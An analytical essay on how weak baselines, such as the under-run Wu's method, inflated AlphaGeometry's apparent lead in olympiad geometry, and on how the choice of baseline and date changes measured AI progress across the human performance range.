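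A count of solved geometry problems cannot measure a method's generality, though generality is a good reason to choose a research topic. Trinh and colleagues list what their approach would need in another field: a formal way to describe its objects, a generator of random starting conditions, an engine that makes deductions, and a way to trace results back to their premises. They give examples of where auxiliary constructions would help outside geometry, but leave that work for later and note that formal descriptions of combinatorics were still very immature. Sinha and colleagues reply that Wu's method extends to solid and higher-dimensional geometry, where rule-based provers struggle, and expect algebraic methods to be useful in areas such as checking compilers. Neither group tests its claim. The systems that reached gold level on the whole exam in 2025 were general language models, which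 resemble neither Wu's method nor AlphaGeometry's engine.

Readability is easier to judge, because the proofs are public. Evan Chen called AlphaGeometry's output "both verifiable and clean" and noted that it uses angles and similar triangles as students do. But Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* (2024) reported that the researchers themselves thought many of the proofs took significantly more steps than the best human ones. Trinh and colleagues explain that AlphaGeometry works with simpler tools than people do, which makes its proofs harder to read.

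The praise for verifiability needs a larger qualification, because Google DeepMind said a computer had checked every solution, yet the check missed the faulty step in the 2020 proof. The proof was readable enough for a person to follow it and find the fault. An algebraic certificate is tedious to read, but a computer can check it completely.

Sinha and colleagues argue against dismissing Wu's method "solely on the basis of its inability to produce human-readable proofs". They see human-like reasoning and general intelligence as separate qualities. They also point out that olympiad contestants use calculation techniques such as "trig bashing" and "bary bashing", which uses barycentric coordinates. A contestant's calculation is far shorter than a typical run of Wu's method, but the contest has no rule that favours angle chasing over calculation.

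Counting only readable proofs and counting any correct verdict are both defensible, but they lead to different baselines. If only readable proofs count, the best earlier score in Trinh and colleagues' table is 9, for DD with fixed rules, and AlphaGeometry leads by 16. If any correct verdict counts, the baseline is at least 15 and the lead is at most 10. Trinh and colleagues compare AlphaGeometry with Wu's method in their abstract, which means counting unreadable proofs. Anyone who accepts that comparison cannot dismiss a better run of Wu's method for being unreadable.

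Readers discussing Google DeepMind's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked Massot's question about AlphaGeometry itself. One noticed that the program solved 18 problems without its neural network and credited about half of the improvement to "non-AI components". Another replied that symbolic deduction with hand-written heuristics used to be mainstream AI. By that older definition, Gelernter's machine, DD and the fixed-rule engine are all AI, so AlphaGeometry's improvement was partly one generation of AI outperforming an earlier one.

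### How common weak baselines are

The best measurement of this problem comes from research on fluids. Fluid motion obeys partial differential equations, which relate changes over time to changes across space. Programs usually solve these equations approximately on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since about 2016, many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster.

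McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the speed of such a network with a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network was better. To count as fair, a comparison had to hold accuracy or running time equal, since a standard solver also gets faster if one accepts a rougher answer, and it had to use an efficient standard method. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of these rules, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair ones tended to report smaller improvements.

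McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles, using stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method beat the network. One network that had been 12 times as fast as its original baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger one. Another network's lead shrank from a factor of about 1,000 to seven. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known articles on simple equations, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. No second team checked their verdicts.

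Wu's method fits the second rule. The re-run cut AlphaGeometry's lead over it from fifteen problems to ten, a smaller correction than most of those ten articles received. The first rule is harder to apply because neither Trinh and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues ran the classical pair beside AlphaGeometry on equal computing budgets, though both tested their own programs with searches of different sizes. The laptop estimate above suggests that AlphaGeometry's lead over the pair could disappear on a small budget.

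They also found that three of the articles they marked down had compared the network with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the results or an appendix. The AlphaGeometry abstract likewise gives the baseline score of 10, while the 18 appears only in the results section, although the 18 depends on AR, which was new in that paper.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage, 80% had abstracts that mentioned speed or computing requirements, compared with only 8% of 60 articles on a type of network known to be slower than standard methods. They attribute this to ordinary incentives rather than dishonesty, because positive results are easier to publish and more likely to be cited.

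They place some of the blame on the older field. Specialists in numerical methods tend to study the theory of their algorithms and seldom test them against one another, so outsiders can't easily tell which is best. Geometry had the same gap, since its specialists had tested their provers mainly on textbook theorems. When Trinh and colleagues got a score of 10 for Wu's method, they had no published result on the same problems to show them that it was low.

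## How the choice of baseline changes the measured speed of progress

A weak baseline makes a new program look better than it is and can make a whole field seem to be moving faster than it is. AlphaGeometry's score of 25 put it close to the average gold medallist. The choice of earlier program as a baseline, and the date given to that program, affect how much of the gap between the average contestant and the gold medallist AlphaGeometry appears to have closed and how long machines appear to have taken to close it.

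### Why people time machines through the human range

All people have similar brains, so the gap between the least and the most able might be small compared with the full range of possible intelligence. If so, an AI that had just reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as a defender of this kind of argument. A forum post, *[Discussion] How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, explains that the width of the human range determines how long people would have between AI that can change the economy and AI that could threaten human survival.

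AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejects the argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* and has looked at how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, noted that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. AI Impacts (2020) later estimated over 30 years for draughts, about 20 for StarCraft, and only three for one test of image classification.

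AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. It counts from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when a program's rating of 2902 passed the highest that any person had achieved. The early rating is doubtful, since another graph puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, but an error of seven years would not change the result much. This measurement was possible because chess had a common rating scale and an association that regularly rated the programs, but geometry provers had neither.

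The starting point affects the measured speed of progress even in games. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Go programs as going from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion in six months. Reaching that level took twenty years if one starts from programs that lost to children even with a large head start.

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of board games, StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease, but none of mathematics. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project on the same question, encountered tasks for which researchers had compared programs only with experts. Olympiad geometry presents a similar difficulty because the human scale for the thirty test problems starts with the average IMO contestant, who is already among the best young mathematicians in their country. If the scale started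 with ordinary pupils, machines might have entered the human range in 1959, when Gelernter's program supposedly matched all but the best high school geometry students. Crossing the range would then have taken 65 years, longer than in chess. The calculations below cover only the top of the human range.

### How much of the range AlphaGeometry crossed

The average contestant would have solved 15.2 of the thirty problems and the average gold medallist 25.9, going by their contest marks. The range between them is 10.7 problems wide. A program that starts below the range and reaches 25 has crossed

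(25 − 15.2) / 10.7 ≈ 92%

of it. If the earlier program was already inside the range, its own score replaces the 15.2.

| Baseline | Score | AlphaGeometry's gain | Share of the range crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as Trinh and colleagues ran it | 10 | 15 | 92% |
| Wu's method, re-run | 15 | 10 | 92% |
| DD+AR with fixed rules for auxiliary points | 18 | 7 | 65% |
| Wu's method and DD+AR side by side | 21 | 4 | 37% |
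| HAGeo's engine with random points | 25 | 0 | 0% |

Re-running Wu's method raised its score from 10 problems to 15, which cut AlphaGeometry's gain over it by a third. The gain still covers 92% of the range between the average contestant and the average gold medalist, because both scores are below the average contestant's. However, the new score is below it by only 0.2 of a problem. Sinha and colleagues could not state four of the problems in JGEX, and if Wu's method can solve one of them, that share drops to 84%. If it can solve all four, the share is 56%.

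The best estimate of what became possible in January 2024 is probably 65%. Wu's method and the old deductive database, both available in 2023, probably also have a combined total of about 18. A total of 17 would give 75%, and 19 would give 56%. The pair that scored 21 includes AR, which AlphaGeometry's developers built, so 37% leaves out part of their contribution. The random-point method reached 25 almost two years later with a much faster engine. That result is relevant to whether the score required a neural network, but it does not show what machines could do before AlphaGeometry.

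AlphaGeometry's score is uncertain too. Excluding its faulty proof of the 2020 problem, it solved 24 problems, which lowers the shares to 82% for a baseline below the range, 56% for a baseline of 18 and 28% for a baseline of 21. The choice of problems makes a larger difference. On all 50 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry is level with the average bronze medallist and almost 14 problems behind the average gold medallist. By that measure, it was still far from the top of the range in January 2024, and its successor, AlphaGeometry2, was the first of the two to reach the top.

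### Three dates for one score

Converting a share of the range into a speed requires the date when machines entered the range. Wu's method scored 15, almost exactly the average contestant's score, so its result can mark the entry, but that result has at least three possible dates. The table measures from each date to December 2024, when TongGeometry's developers reported a score of 30, well above the gold average.

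| What the date refers to | Date | Time from average contestant to gold |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's publication of the method | 1978 | 46 years |
| The paper describing JGEX | 2011 | 13 years |
| The test by Sinha and colleagues | April 2024 | 8 months |

Sinha and colleagues also reported that Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solve 27 problems. If a pair of programs counts, the last interval is even shorter, because machine results entered and left the range in the same paper.

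The 1978 date is too early, because nobody could have obtained the score then. Some of the test problems date from as late as 2022, and even for similar older problems, the computers of 1978 had too little memory. Speed was less of an obstacle. Wu's method solved 15 problems, 14 of them in under five seconds each on the laptop, and Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours per problem. A computer about 35,000 times slower could therefore have solved those 14 within that limit, if it had enough memory. Personal computers had tens of kilobytes of memory in the late 1970s and around 16 megabytes in the mid-1990s, a thousandth of the laptop's 16 gigabytes. Sinha and colleagues do not report how much memory each proof used, so it is hard to tell when ordinary computers had enough.

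The necessary hardware and software were almost certainly available by 2011. A good desktop computer could hold 16 gigabytes of memory and was only a few times slower than the laptop, and JGEX contained the complete version of Wu's method by 2012 at the latest. They may have been available earlier, given Chou's programs of the 1980s and Novotný's Gröbner basis proofs of 2004.

People found out what the method could do in April 2024, at least a decade after it first could do it. The gap would be short in a field where someone tests every new program. Under its usual rule, described in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts records the best result it is confident of at each date. If it knows only that an advance came between two years, it uses the later one. Applying this rule strictly could date Wu's score of 15 to April 2024, three months after AlphaGeometry's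 25, so the score would never count as a record.

Online leaderboards have the same weakness. Wizwand's *Geometry Theorem Proving on IMO-30 (test)* lists scores of 15 for a rule-based engine alone, 24 for AlphaGeometry, 25 for random points and 28 for HAGeo. It dates all four November 2025, the month of the HAGeo paper, so a plot by date would show the whole rise from 15 to 28 in a single month.

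Both ends of the range should also be dated in the same way. The 46-year figure measures from the publication of an idea to the first successful run of a program. If Wu's method is dated by its idea, the later programs should be too, and their ideas are older than the programs. AlphaGeometry uses a type of network that dates from 2017. HAGeo relies on linear elimination and familiar advice about where lines and circles meet, and someone could have programmed both decades ago. On that basis, nobody knows how long the crossing took. Measuring from one working program to another gives 13 years or more, which is the most defensible of the three intervals.

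### Measuring a jump against a trend

AI Impacts has a separate measure for sudden progress, which is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same advance, minus the years that actually passed. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The 200 extra units represent 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity.

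*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for jumps in 37 technological trends. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Another 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts do not show how common jumps are in general.

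The method needs at least two points before the possible jump, since one point has no slope. For geometry, one could take the deductive database, which dates from 2000 and solves seven of the thirty problems, and Wu's method in JGEX, dated 2011. With the original score of 10 for Wu's method, the earlier rate of progress is

(10 − 7) / 11 ≈ 0.27 problems a year.

AlphaGeometry's gain of 15 problems is then worth 55 years of progress. It took 13, so AlphaGeometry arrived 42 years early. With the corrected score of 15, the earlier rate is

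(15 − 7) / 11 ≈ 0.73 problems a year,

and the gain of 10 problems is worth 13.75 years. AlphaGeometry arrived less than a year early.

A change of five problems in one old program's score determines whether the measurement shows a clear discontinuity or none. The correction makes the earlier progress steeper and the jump smaller. But neither result can support a conclusion about the speed of progress, because the trend also changes greatly with the date assigned to Wu's method. If we date it to Chou's programs of the 1980s, the deductive database's score of seven was never a record, and the best score did not change for decades. The earlier rate of progress is then zero, so any gain would count as infinitely many years ahead of the trend.

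Even a reliable jump in the score might not reflect a jump in the underlying technology. Grace gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Proofs have a similar threshold, because a program that lacks one auxiliary point scores zero on the problem, however much of the proof it has found. HAGeo's engine solves 15 problems alone and 25 when random points are added, partly because it is fast enough to try thousands of combinations. Years of gradual improvement in an engine's speed could therefore appear all at once as new solutions.

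### General language models

A separate line of progress, starting from zero, involves general language models that write whole proofs in ordinary prose. GPT-4 solved none of the thirty problems in AlphaGeometry's results table of January 2024. About a year later, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, both of which reason at length before answering, solved none of the thirty or the fifty problems. They also found that the language models they had trained for AlphaGeometry2 could write complete proofs as well as suggest points, and saw this as a sign that language models might eventually manage without a symbolic engine.

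That took only a few months. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the IMO, including the one conventional geometry problem, Problem 2, which involves two intersecting circles and the circumcentre of a triangle. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the problem as a "total grind" for people and says the models ground through it too.

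In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the contest's markers expected the models' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 to earn full marks, but found the geometry answers very unpleasant to look through. That description suggests calculation, but it does not establish whether the proofs used coordinates. The evidence of calculation is clearer for Problem 1, a counting problem about lines in the plane. A person can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models proved this step with paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to their lack of spatial intuition.

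The models' scores rose again in 2026. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reported that Huawei's system Celia also got full marks, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants did. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four more systems and reported 42 for each.

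Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO was a geometry problem about a triangle and the midpoints of two of its sides. The system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* received full credit for it without using a formal prover or any other outside tool, and scored 30 points overall, earning a gold medal. Its developers at NVIDIA have released the submitted proofs, so anyone can check what method it used.

General language models therefore went from zero on the thirty problems to full marks on a new geometry problem in about 18 months, counting from GPT-4's result, or around half a year, counting from the zeros for o1 and Gemini. Both figures probably exaggerate how sudden the change was. The zeros count only complete proofs, so a model could have improved a great deal without scoring, whereas the human averages include marks for partial work. The later evidence also consists of only one or two problems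 a year, and a solver with an even chance on each would solve two in a row a quarter of the time. But several systems from different companies have now solved such problems, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Correcting the score for Wu's method from 10 problems to 15 hardly changes the measured progress of language models, because they are compared with earlier language models, which scored zero. Geometry is also a small part of what the newer systems do. The IMO usually has two geometry problems, worth 14 points together, and a gold medal in 2026 took 29, so a geometry prover alone could not have come close to gold.

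The choice of baseline also affects how much progress language models appear to have made. Epoch AI argues that the gold medals at the 2025 IMO showed little new ability, because earlier models could already do almost as well. Two months before the IMO, Google had announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem from the United States olympiad. That problem was harder than any of the five solved at the IMO, according to ratings by Evan Chen, the coach who had assessed AlphaGeometry's proofs. Epoch AI sees the main advance as reliability, since the new models had only one submission per problem. Its argument resembles that of Sinha and colleagues, except that the stronger baseline is an earlier language model.

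### What forecasters expected of geometry

Two years before AlphaGeometry, some forecasters already expected geometry to be easy for machines. In late 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win an IMO gold medal by 2025. Christiano gave a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

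Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of one of the contests, defined as Problem 6, or Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry. In the discussion below the post, Christiano guessed that, with enough effort, conventional programs could solve most olympiad geometry problems, including problems that people need insight to solve.

Another participant, who had served on the jury of a contest similar to the IMO, went further and thought a program that solved most IMO geometry was very likely already possible. In this person's view, the main difficulty was turning the text into algebra, after which programs for solving polynomial systems should handle the problems easily. The participant reasoned that juries reject a problem if contestants could solve it by routine calculation within the time limit, but don't worry about calculations that would take a person many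 hours, which a computer can also do.

Tests two years later partly supported these expectations. Wu's method solved only half of the thirty problems, so "easily" was too optimistic for the software that existed. The remark about translation was more accurate, since the wording of a problem seems to affect the method a great deal. Christiano's prediction was also more accurate, since HAGeo solved most of the problems without a neural network, after considerable effort by its developers.

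Geometry also affected the forecasts for gold. The former jury member pointed out that a geometry solver could earn 14 points, and an AI would then need only an easy combinatorics problem and one problem in algebra or number theory. In a favourable year such as 2015, when several problems suited calculation, a specialised program might score 35 without any general mathematical ability. Christiano agreed that an AI might win gold this way, and was more confident that it would not solve the hardest problems.

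This view implies that success in geometry alone should not have changed anyone's forecast much. Yet in 2024 a commenter on the same page cited the combined score of 27 for Wu's method and AlphaGeometry as a sign that Yudkowsky was on track to win. Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from 1978, contributed two of those 27 problems, and all of them were in geometry, which Christiano had already set aside as easy for machines. At that year's IMO, according to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds, while DeepMind's systems took up to three days on others.

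Yudkowsky's side did win, but because of the results of general language models in July 2025. An online prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt transition from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would not have changed either estimate.

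Christiano also said that a sudden success in the bet would reveal little about fields where many groups compete, because theorem proving had roughly "no trend to extrapolate" and few people had invested in it. The lack of investment matters for AlphaGeometry as well. Only a handful of academics had worked on classical provers, so when a large company put researchers and thousands of processors into the field, a jump was likely whether or not neural networks were the best tool for it.

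### Did the 2024 result overstate neural progress?

Chervonyi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AlphaGeometry, call the language model "a key" to its success and cite the rise from 14 problems solved to 25. Two other groups give reasons to think that the language model mattered less. Sinha and colleagues thought that purely traditional methods might eventually outperform AlphaGeometry, and Duan and colleagues achieved this with HAGeo.

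The two sides mostly disagree about what would have replaced the network. The figure of 14 is the engine's score with no replacement, using only the points in the problem. Since 14 is below the average contestant's score, the network gets credit on this baseline for the whole 92% of the human range that AlphaGeometry crossed. If fixed rules had chosen the points, the network's share would be seven problems, or 65% of the range. If Wu's method had run alongside the engine, the network would have added six problems that neither could solve. The network helped in all three comparisons, but only in the first was it needed to reach the human range.

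Sinha and colleagues call AlphaGeometry a major breakthrough in their abstract, and their own best score depends on it. They rightly object to the baseline of 10, because it made old software look weaker than it was.

HAGeo supports the stronger claim that a program could reach this level without learning, at least on the thirty problems. But it came 22 months after AlphaGeometry, and its developers could study AlphaGeometry's engine and correct its weaknesses. It is therefore better evidence that the neural network was unnecessary than that anyone in 2023 was close to reaching this level without one.
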